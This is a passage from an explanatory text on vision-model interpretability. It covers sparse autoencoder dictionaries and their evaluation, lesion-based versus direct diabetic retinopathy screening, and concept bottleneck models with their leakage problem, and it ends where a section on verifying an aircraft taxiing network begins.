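The encoder multiplies the activations by a table of weights, W, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. This gives one coefficient, z, for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its entry's direction, a column of D with length one, and adds up the results to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average of

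‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum after λ penalises every coefficient above zero, so it favours descriptions that use few entries.

In the two-unit example, the dictionary can exactly rebuild (3, 4) as 5 × dog or as 3 × wheel plus 4 × grass. The coefficients add up to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours "dog". The penalty also makes the coefficient too small. With "dog" alone and a coefficient of z, the quantity to minimise is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5.

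The Top-k autoencoder avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients. If each entry's encoder weights equal its direction, the coefficients in the example are 3 for wheel, 4 for grass and 5 for dog. With k = 1, only the 5 for dog remains, and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4). In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained such autoencoders on CLIP and two other encoders, with 8,192 entries and k set to 32, 64 or 128.

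Training with either method produces a numbered list of directions, which a person or another program has to name, because neither method refers to concepts such as dogs.

### Where the names come from

The usual way to name an entry is to run many pictures through the encoder, collect those that activate the entry most strongly and look for what they share. Sharma (2026) did this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* for a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. One entry responded mainly to rear landing gear, but naming it "landing gear" would leave out that it also responded to some engines and that its strongest examples all showed Boeing 737s.

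The pictures that activate an entry most strongly may also share something unrelated to it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model named an entry "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" based on its top pictures. The paper's own method described the same entry as thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

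That method uses a vision-language model, which connects a language model to an image encoder. Ferrando and colleagues give the encoder a blank white picture, add the chosen entry's direction to the activations at every position, and ask the language model to describe the picture. Because the picture is blank, the description should reflect the added direction. Random directions gave much worse descriptions, so the descriptions depended on the entry.

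Each description was graded using pictures that an image generator drew from it. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the entry more than a random photograph does, so chance is 0.5.

| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five top pictures with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top pictures and steering together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

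Steering alone did worse than the older method of using top pictures, but combining the two did best. Top pictures show what activates an entry, while steering shows how the entry affects later parts of the system. When the two methods gave similar descriptions of an entry, the description from top pictures also tended to score higher, so researchers can use this similarity to find the more reliable names.

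Ferrando and colleagues also examined the 300 entries on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the older method used heatmaps, its descriptions named an animal in over 40 per cent of cases where the steering description named a background. Covering the patches where the entry was inactive reduced this to about 8 per cent. These rates assume that the steering description is correct, and they don't apply to the whole dictionary because the entries were chosen for their disagreement. After discarding entries with poor scores, the researchers had usable descriptions for about 5,000 of the 7,690 active entries.

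*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the labelled entries of a language model's autoencoder instead of naming visual entries. The researchers train the layer that connects an image encoder to the language model so that the autoencoder's dictionary can reconstruct the picture's activations. A patch showing a dog should then activate the existing entry for "dog". The share of top entries that matched something in the picture roughly tripled. However, the training changes the network to fit the labels, so this method can't show what an existing network had already learned.

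The choice of encoder also affects whether a named entry can be used to locate an object in the image. With DINOv2, the patch that most strongly activated an object's entry lay inside the box around that object 93 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for CLIP with the same language model. With CLIP, a patch of background could activate "cat" because a cat was elsewhere in the picture.

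### Strengthening and removing an entry

To strengthen an entry, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the activations. To remove it, they subtract its coefficient times its direction, then run the remaining layers as usual. Suppose the two-unit layer receives a picture in which the dog entry has strength 5 and the wheel entry has strength 2. Its activations are (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4). Removing the dog subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (2, 0), which is the wheel. Switching off the second unit instead would leave (5, 0), which represents a wheel of strength 5.

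In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often strengthening an entry has a specific effect. CLIP can compare a picture with written words, so they recorded how its probabilities over 5,000 words changed when they set an entry to a high value in every patch. They counted an entry as steerable if it scored above 1/10, which is the score for moving all the probability evenly onto ten words. Of 12,000 entries in a late layer, 1,322 were steerable. About 100 could push all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon".

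Steering the dictionary's entries reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering single units reached about 50. The comparison covered a quarter of each, and there are far more entries than units. A similar share of each was steerable, so the dictionary's main advantage was its size. Joseph and colleagues point out that the score also ignores meaning. An entry that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two related words.

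Joseph and colleagues also suppressed entries to solve practical problems. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across the picture, and suppressing entries for written text defended against this better than earlier methods did. Suppressing an entry for blond hair made the classification of gender in portraits more accurate. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering with a dictionary trained without labels raised a large CLIP model's accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than it had for a smaller model.

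Kravets and colleagues' method lets an engineer edit only the patches that contain an object. Subtracting one direction and adding another can change the description "a running dog" to "a running cat" without changing the rest of the scene. They report that the method is 35 per cent better at removing objects and 47 per cent better at replacing them than the best methods that edit the image encoder.

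### Permanent edits with SALVE

All of these edits last only while a program applies them. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, instead used a dictionary to change a network's weights permanently. He trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations that feed the last layer of ResNet-18, a small network that he had adapted to ten ImageNet categories. For each category, he looked for the entry with the largest average value. To suppress that entry, he replaced each last-layer weight w with

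w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the part that the weight's input unit plays in the entry's direction, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the score for "church" depends on two units with activations of 1, weights of 2 and 1, and c values of 0.8 and 0.1. The score starts at 3. With α = 1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.9 and the score falls to 1.3. Flovik also measures how much a category depends on the entry by calculating the α at which the score reaches zero. Here that α is 10, because the second unit hardly belongs to the entry and its weight stays above zero long after the first weight has reached zero.

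On the test pictures, suppressing the church entry reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other nine categories. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the model's answer changed from "church" to "golf ball". Two other methods suppressed a category equally well. One temporarily adds a dictionary direction, and the other edits the weights using a single example picture and no dictionary. A company can also remove a whole category by blocking its label, as Google did with gorillas, so this result provides little evidence about the value of finding features.

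An entry shared between categories is more informative. Flovik found one that responded to towers, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network had other evidence for them, such as stained glass. Suppressing the entry also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, an effect that would be hard to guess from its name. The network had apparently learned to treat towers as evidence against a chainsaw.

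Ten distinct categories make an easy test. When Flovik repeated the experiment with 100, more entries were shared between categories and the side effects were larger.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

An edit can work even if the dictionary does not match the features the network uses. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a layer of 100 units as the true features and produced activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. Some features occurred much more often than others, as in real data. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a good result. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features,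 and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

Almost all the features found were common. Someone searching for shortcuts could therefore miss a cue as rare as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, because it could be important for one category and still not have its own feature.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on language models, with one component fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how well a language model can explain the entries, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

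The random versions were only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder still learned. In one version, the directions could also move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, so the learned part could be up to 0.6 times the direction's length. The near tie shows that high scores on these tests are not enough to prove that a dictionary has found a network's own features, though trained dictionaries may still find some.

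### Comparisons with concepts that people have labelled

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter test for image encoders. It used bird photographs in which people had marked attributes such as a striped belly, and street and household scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, a program looked for up to three entries that together responded to the right pictures, because autoencoders often split one concept across several entries. An F1 score combines the share of responses that are correct with the share of the right pictures found, and 1 is perfect. If 100 pictures show a striped belly and two entries each respond to a different 40 of them, with no false alarms, each entry alone has an F1 score of 0.57 and the pair scores 0.89.

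Such a match can be a coincidence, for example if striped birds often sit on reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator change one attribute at a time, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. If the entries for "striped" switch on in 40 per cent of such edits and those for "solid" switch off in 30 per cent, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 out of a possible 2.

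Trained dictionaries did much better on this test than an untrained autoencoder or random activations, which both scored close to zero. For vision, this partly answers the doubts that Korznikov and colleagues raised. The monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how similar an entry's top pictures are to one another, hardly differed between trained and random dictionaries.

The test also exposed weaknesses in the trained dictionaries. On the bird pictures, they matched the attributes much less well than linear classifiers trained to find those attributes in the same encoder's output. The output therefore contained information about the attributes that the dictionaries did not separate into individual entries. Making a dictionary larger often improved the matches in the original photographs but worsened the response to edited ones. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their method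 can only judge labelled concepts, so an entry for something useful but unlabelled does not improve a dictionary's result.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual measures of interpretability agree. They trained autoencoders on all 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three encoders and three picture collections, and compared these measures with their own score. To compute it, a program divides each picture into 16 squares and captions each square. A language model reads captions from five pictures that strongly activate an entry, guesses the concept, and uses this guess to predict the entry's activation in the squares of ten new pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

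The reconstructions captured 89 to 99 per cent of the variation, but the new score never rose above 0.43. It did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures. For example, the combination with the best monosemanticity score reached only 0.16 on the new score, and the combination with the best new score had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores. Among the standard measures, the only strong correlations were between three measures of the dictionary's structure, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to what the theory predicts.

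Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with people's judgments, and the two correlated at 0.62. The comparison covered two dictionary entries and 14 pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The captions also lose visual detail, which could make a clear entry look obscure. Some of the dictionaries were hardly sparse, with about half of their entries active at a time. The study gives a strong reason not to rely on a single measure, but it doesn't reliably show how readable the best dictionaries can be.

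### Different dictionaries from different training runs

If the entries belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same ones. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on each of several layers, changing only the random starting weights. Li paired each sampled entry with the entry in another dictionary whose direction matched it best, then removed each separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. A second change in the same direction but half as large would barely pass.

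| Encoder and layer | Entries in each dictionary | Pairs that passed | Sampled entries that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No entry passed when Li paired it with one from a dictionary of random directions, so the agreement between trained dictionaries was not due to chance. But an engineer who removed an entry found in one training run often could not have made the same edit using another run's dictionary. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 pictures, and more data might make the results more stable.

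Entries can point the same way and still have different effects, because they may be active in different patches. At the edited layer, the relative difference between two removals is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, r is the ratio of their overall strengths and ρ measures how closely their coefficients agree from patch to patch. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is 0.8, the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25. A rule based on this formula wrongly predicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers can quickly screen a dictionary for entries that are likely to be stable.

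Some variation between dictionaries might be harmless. Fel and colleagues found that InceptionV1's curve detectors read from one continuous range of angles. One dictionary might divide that range at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and another at 15, 45 and 75, and neither would be wrong. If such differences were the main cause of the variation, a weighted combination of entries from the second dictionary should usually reproduce the effect of removing an entry from the first. Li tried this, and the number of successes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most stable setting.

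Flovik, by contrast, found that suppressing a category had a consistent effect across ten autoencoders, although their entries differed. Each edit targeted the entry most active for a category, in the layer just before the network's answer. The network's training labels had already defined those categories, so it is less surprising that suppressing them worked in every run.

### Proposed improvements

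The simplest remedy is to use a smaller dictionary. In a preliminary experiment on the same DINOv2 layer, Li found that 70 per cent of pairs passed with 3,072 entries, compared with 41 per cent with 6,144. This fits Klotz and colleagues' advice to use moderate sizes, though a smaller dictionary has room for fewer rare features.

Jacquier and colleagues instead changed the training objective, adding a penalty on the values that a Top-k autoencoder discards. An entry just outside the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so without the penalty, nothing discourages it from being moderately active for many unrelated pictures. With k = 32, the penalty raised the average monosemanticity score from 0.35 to 0.47 for an encoder trained on labelled pictures, without making the reconstruction worse. The gain for CLIP was smaller, from 0.50 to 0.53.

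These gains would be weak evidence on their own, since the monosemanticity score barely differs between trained and random dictionaries. Jacquier and colleagues also used ImageNet's labels to find the most common category among the pictures that activate each entry, and measured what share of those pictures belonged to it. For the encoder trained on labels, this share rose from 24 to 38 per cent. But the measure favours entries for whole objects over entries for parts, because an entry for wheels, for example, should respond to pictures from many categories.

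### A name that comes after the measurement

The Sobel filter was designed for a specific purpose, so an output that doesn't fit that purpose points to a bug. Someone names a dictionary entry only after training, based on a sample of its behaviour. If the "landing gear" entry responds to an engine, the network may be working as trained and the name may be wrong. An engineer who removed that entry to stop the network from using landing gear would also remove some of the information it uses to recognise engines.

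Hand-engineered systems did not offer a better way to single out objects, though. No single number in HOG represents a tower, and none in the Fisher vector system represented a copyright tag. If tags were common enough in its training data, a sparse autoencoder might represent the tag with a single entry, which an engineer could remove. The engineer would still have to paste tags into new pictures to find out whether the entry responds specifically to tags or to any small lettering.

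## Eye screening and other decisions made through named findings

People name a sparse autoencoder's entries only after training. Engineers can instead name the findings first, train a detector for each, and base the final decision on the detectors' outputs. Developers have built screening systems for diabetic eye disease both this way and as single networks trained to diagnose directly from a photograph, so the two designs can be compared on the same task.

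Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors recognise it in photographs by its lesions, which include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages (bleeding) and exudates (deposits left by leaking vessels). Early treatment can prevent most of the sight loss, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend.

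### Two routes from photograph to diagnosis

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, built the direct kind of system at Google. They took a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 128,175 retinal photographs. Three to seven eye doctors had graded each photograph for severity. The network received the photographs and grades, but no information about where the lesions were or what they looked like. The final system averages ten networks and gives the probability that a patient needs a referral.

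A person still has to choose the probability above which the system refers someone. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, but reduces specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Gulshan and colleagues tested two thresholds on two collections of photographs.

| Test photographs | Aim of the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
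|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 (United States) | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 (United States) | Few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 (France) | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 (France) | Few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Gulshan and colleagues think the network probably learned to recognise lesions, but they write that "the exact features being used are still unknown". They trained it on pictures from many clinics and cameras to make it less likely to rely on quirks of the equipment, a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

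IDx-DR looks explicitly for lesions. Michael Abràmoff's group at the University of Iowa and his company IDx developed it over almost two decades. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and other lesions. Most are convolutional networks, each trained on its own kind of lesion, and together they learned from over a million small patches of retinal photographs. The microaneurysm detector instead uses a bank of filters at several scales. A separately trained program combines the detectors' outputs into one decision.

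Earlier lesion detectors were mostly hand-engineered. *A systematic review on deep learning techniques for diabetic retinopathy classification* describes methods that used brightness thresholds and rules about shapes and regions, and reports that they worked in controlled settings but performed poorly on varied images. According to Gulshan and colleagues, one of the Abràmoff group's earlier systems had a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent on Messidor-2 but a specificity of only 59.4 per cent, so it would have referred about four in ten of the people who did not need referral. The group later replaced most of its detectors with convolutional networks while keeping the same list of lesions, and reports much better results.

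The list lets engineers test the system in stages, as Lowe did with SIFT. They can check the haemorrhage detector against photographs in which experts have marked the haemorrhages, and retrain that detector alone if it misses too many. The direct network has no separate stages to test, so an engineer who finds a missed case can only add training pictures, change the training or move the threshold.

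### The 2018 trial of IDx-DR

In the first half of 2017, the IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics across the United States. After four hours of training, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took two pictures of each eye. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company held the software so that IDx could not alter it during the study.

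The analysis covered the 819 people for whom both the readers and the software reached a result. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 people, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The organisers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the study to obtain enough cases. The main statistical analysis corrected the specificity for this change and gave a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. At these rates, a clinic that screened 1,000 people, 200 of them with the disease, would detect about 174 cases, miss 26 and refer 74 people unnecessarily.

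Both figures exceeded the targets agreed in advance, 85 and 82.5 per cent. The true sensitivity could still be below its target, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent. The missed cases were mostly less severe, and the software detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

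Knowing what the detectors look for helped Abràmoff and colleagues interpret the higher specificity in people over 65. They suggest that this is because younger people often have a shiny membrane on the retina that the software can mistake for exudates. Like HP's account of its webcam, their explanation is plausible and testable, in this case by running the exudate detector on healthy young eyes.

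On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had authorised IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a doctor receives a message either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

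Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which notes that the software can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. The FDA's rules for this class of device require documentation of the algorithm, clinical testing, user training and a plan for handling later software changes, but they don't require lesion detectors. An engineer at IDx can inspect the lesion findings, but the software reports only the picture quality and whether it found disease, so a doctor using it can't see which lesion led to a referral or correct a false lesion finding.

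### Altered photographs and claims of robustness

Supporters also argue that lesion detectors are harder to fool. Lynch, Shah and colleagues (2017) drew attention to failures of the direct design in *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) then compared the two designs on photographs of diseased eyes with adversarial perturbations, which were slight changes to a limited number of pixels. The designs had done equally well on unaltered photographs, but direct networks were significantly more likely to misdiagnose the altered ones.

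One possible reason is that a diseased retina usually has several kinds of lesion, so a change that makes one detector miss the haemorrhages may not stop another from detecting the exudates. But the detectors are mostly convolutional networks, which perturbations can also fool. A perturbation designed for one network often has less effect on another, so the strongest test of the lesion design would use attacks designed for its own detectors and the program that combines them.

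The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. Three of the nine people who wrote the 2018 study worked at IDx, and Abràmoff, who took part in both studies, was the company's founder and president (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). A comparison by a group with no stake in either design would be stronger evidence, though the commercial interest doesn't make the finding wrong. Google likewise paid for the study of its own network.

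Abràmoff and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness. Haemorrhages and exudates are signs of the disease in every ethnic group, so detectors for them should be less prone to racial bias than a direct network, which can use any pattern in the image. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but it did not test a direct network for comparison, and with only 198 cases it could have missed moderate differences between groups.

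### Newer systems and the trouble with comparing trials

As of 2026, both designs remain in use. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists three makers with clearances for this kind of device: AEYE Health, Eyenuk and Digital Diagnostics, which now sells the system from the 2018 trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version of that system, made for a cheaper handheld camera, that still uses separate lesion detectors. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes AEYE Health's product as deep learning but does not state whether it detects lesions separately. In research, the direct design is more common. *PARAGraph* (2026) notes that most deep models grade the whole image without explicitly representing lesion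 types or locations.

Published accuracy figures do not settle which design is better. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, compare their product's sensitivity of 93 per cent with about 87 per cent for IDx-DR. But the trial of their product included only 57 people with the disease, of whom it detected 53, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity, from 83 to 97 per cent, includes the IDx-DR result. The two trials also enrolled different patients.

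The choice of reference standard can make an even larger difference. In the 2024 trial, the new version's sensitivity was 97.3 per cent when the Wisconsin readers graded the same handheld photographs that the software had analysed. With the software's answers unchanged, it was 79.6 per cent when they graded wider photographs and retinal scans, which showed disease that the handheld camera had missed. Gulshan's network had the easier kind of test, since its reference was the majority opinion of doctors looking at the photographs it had analysed. Its 97.5 per cent and IDx-DR's 87.2 per cent are therefore weak evidence of which design is better.

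Comparing systems is fairer when they are tested on the same patients. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports a study of seven screening programs in which only one performed as well as human screeners. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2025) reports sensitivities from 51 to 86 per cent in routine use, well below most trial results. Neither source groups the programs by type of design, so they show that accuracy varies but not whether lesion detectors help.

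### Concept bottleneck models

IDx-DR is an example of a more general design, the concept bottleneck model, in which a network must first predict named concepts and then make its decision from those alone. Another example is a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its first stage marks signs of disease in a three-dimensional scan of the retina, and its second recommends how urgently to refer the patient.

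Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the design systematically. For an image x, the model computes

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a deep network that predicts a list of concept values, ĉ, and f is a smaller model that turns that list into a decision, ŷ. The image can affect the decision only through ĉ. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the labels for its concept.

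Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. The independent method trains f on the true concept values, as people labelled them, and trains g separately. The sequential method trains g first, then trains f on the values that g predicts. The joint method trains both at once to minimise

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. When λ is close to zero, the model is free to use the concept units for anything that improves the decision, as in an ordinary network.

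The methods were tested on two tasks. In the first, models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use the same signs to assign the grade. In the second, models identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the typical error in the knee grade (root mean square error) and the share of birds each model misidentified.

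| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees, where medical practice already defines the grade in terms of the concepts. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, every bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network, probably partly because the 112 attributes leave out some of what distinguishes the 200 species.

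Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts and the decision side by side. It misidentified 16.2 per cent of birds, fewer than any model in the table. But the network does not use the concept predictions to make its decision, so changing one does not affect the decision. A screening program could likewise display a list of lesions beside its diagnosis without having used the list to make the diagnosis.

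### Correcting one concept

In a true bottleneck, a person who disagrees with a concept can change its value and run f again. Suppose a simplified knee model computes

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

with both concepts on a scale from 0 to 3. For one X-ray, the model predicts 2 for narrowing and 2.5 for spurs, so the grade is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The grade falls to 1.2, and the finding of a narrowed joint still counts as before. The radiologist also learns how much the spur mattered to the decision.

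To measure the benefit, Koh and colleagues replaced the concepts predicted for test images with the true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, chosen in random order. Both results are for a person whose corrections are always right. The bird test is especially favourable because it gives every bird of a species the same attributes.

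*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applies the method to retinal photographs. It adapts a grading network to predict six diagnostic concepts, then trains a simple classifier to grade the disease from those predictions. A second version uses only the four most common lesions, because there were few labelled examples of the others. A doctor could use such a model to remove a false haemorrhage and see the new grade, which IDx-DR's two messages do not allow. The doctor could correct only the findings that the model was trained to predict.

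### How hidden information leaks through the concepts

Correcting a concept is only useful if its value means what its name suggests. A concept such as "bone spur present" should need only a yes or a no, but the model passes on a number, which can hold more information. When concept values carry extra information about the decision, researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model uses only this concept, and that any value above 0.5 counts as "present". Two patients both have a spur, but one has mild arthritis (grade 1) and the other severe arthritis (grade 3). Joint training can lower the error in the decision by setting the spur value to 0.7 for the first patient and 0.9 for the second, with

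grade = 10 × spur value − 6

This gives the correct grades, 1 and 3. The concept also appears perfectly accurate, since both patients have a spur. A radiologist then looks at the first X-ray, agrees that there is a spur and sets the value to 1. The grade jumps from 1 to 4, which is not on the scale. The radiologist only confirmed the model's prediction, but doing so erased the hidden information about severity.

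Leakage also makes explanations misleading. The model appears to grade the second knee as severe because of a spur, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 may come from anything in the image, including a shortcut such as a hospital's label on the X-ray. Deleting a concept from the list might not stop the model from using it, because the remaining values can carry the same information.

Koh and colleagues saw a failure of this general kind. When they trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. The concept units' values had diverged from their labels, and the final stage depended on those values. A model can therefore have the structure of a concept bottleneck without the control that the structure seems to provide, though the experiment does not show what the values encoded.

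Leakage can occur even if the detectors learn only their own concepts. A large spur in a badly damaged knee is easier to see than a small one, so a detector may give it a higher value. If f trains on these values, as in the sequential method, it can learn to use the detector's confidence as a sign of severity.

### Closing the leak, or giving the information its own route

The most direct remedy is to train f on the true concept values, so that it cannot learn to use the detectors' finer variations as a code. In Koh and colleagues' tests, this independent method responded best to corrections once they had replaced all of the knee concepts. However, it was slightly less accurate on knees without corrections, and its error rate on birds was about four percentage points higher than the joint method's. An engineer can go further and round each value to yes or no before passing it on, but this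 also discards legitimate doubt, because a haemorrhage detected with 51 per cent confidence would count as much as one detected with 99 per cent confidence.

Adding concepts can also help. A knee model with a separate value for joint narrowing is less likely to encode that information in the value for spurs. However, labelling is expensive, and Koh and colleagues list the need for labelled concepts as a drawback of the design. They cite earlier work in which online workers compared pairs of examples and proposed concepts that distinguished one from the other.

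A language model can propose a list of named concepts with less human work. For a robin, it might suggest "orange breast" and "thin beak", and a model such as CLIP can then score each photograph against these phrases without hand-labelled attributes. But engineers then have no labels to check the scores against. CLIP's score for "thin beak" might rise for any small garden bird, and the final classifier could use it as a sign of one. A longer list makes this worse, because the scores can together carry more information that the names do not describe. A sensible compromise is to let the language model suggest concepts but have people label enough pictures to test each one.

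Other designers let the image influence the decision directly, so that the decision does not depend on the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues call this a side channel and warn that it makes correcting a concept less effective, because the direct route may contain the same concept. Two retinal systems from 2026 use such a route. *PARAGraph* represents each lesion by its type, size and position, but also feeds information from the whole image into the decision in case the program that finds the lesions makes mistakes. It reports better grading than earlier methods on three collections of photographs, and predictions that are robust to errors in the lesion maps.

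*HierarchiRetina* (2026) starts from an ordinary image network and adds maps of five kinds of lesion through a learned gate:

combined features = image features + γ × lesion-guided features

Training begins with γ at zero, so the lesion maps have no effect unless they prove useful during training. Even then, they mainly determine which parts of the image features the network emphasises. In a simplified version, suppose the image features alone give a severity of 2.0, the lesion-guided part contributes at most 1.0 before being multiplied by γ, and γ is 0.2. The severity is then at most 2.2, and a doctor who erased every lesion from the maps could lower it only to 2.0.

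The gate protects patients from errors in the lesion maps, but it also limits the effect of a doctor's corrections. A system whose output hardly changes when a program wrongly adds a haemorrhage may respond just as little when a doctor correctly removes one. Designers have to decide how far to trust the lesion maps, and *HierarchiRetina* leaves much of that decision to training.

### A designed list with learned detectors

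Koh and colleagues compare their method with traditional feature engineering because in both cases people specify the quantities on which the decision depends. The engineers who designed HOG also wrote the formula for each quantity. In a concept bottleneck, people only name each quantity and supply labelled examples, and training produces the formula. People therefore again choose what the first stage passes to the second, but each detector is as hard to interpret as any other deep network.

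A detector can therefore learn a shortcut for its own concept. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and against a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the independent and joint bottlenecks. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor clue to wing colour.

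The bottlenecks still made about twice as many errors as the independent model did on ordinary photographs, and their detectors got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong instead of 3. Some information about the background had probably reached the decision through the attributes. Checking the detectors on photographs like those used in training would not have revealed this, because the background would have predicted the attributes there too. Engineers can test each detector separately, but they need pictures in which the finding appears outside its usual surroundings, such as haemorrhages photographed with a camera that the training clinics never used.

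## Proving properties of a network that steers an aircraft

Tests on new pictures can expose a shortcut, but they cover only the pictures collected. Verification aims to prove that a specified condition holds for every input in a defined set. One of its main test cases is TaxiNet, a research network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on its wing. The aircraft steers by these estimates, so a bad one could take it off the pavement.

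### A condition and a set of inputs

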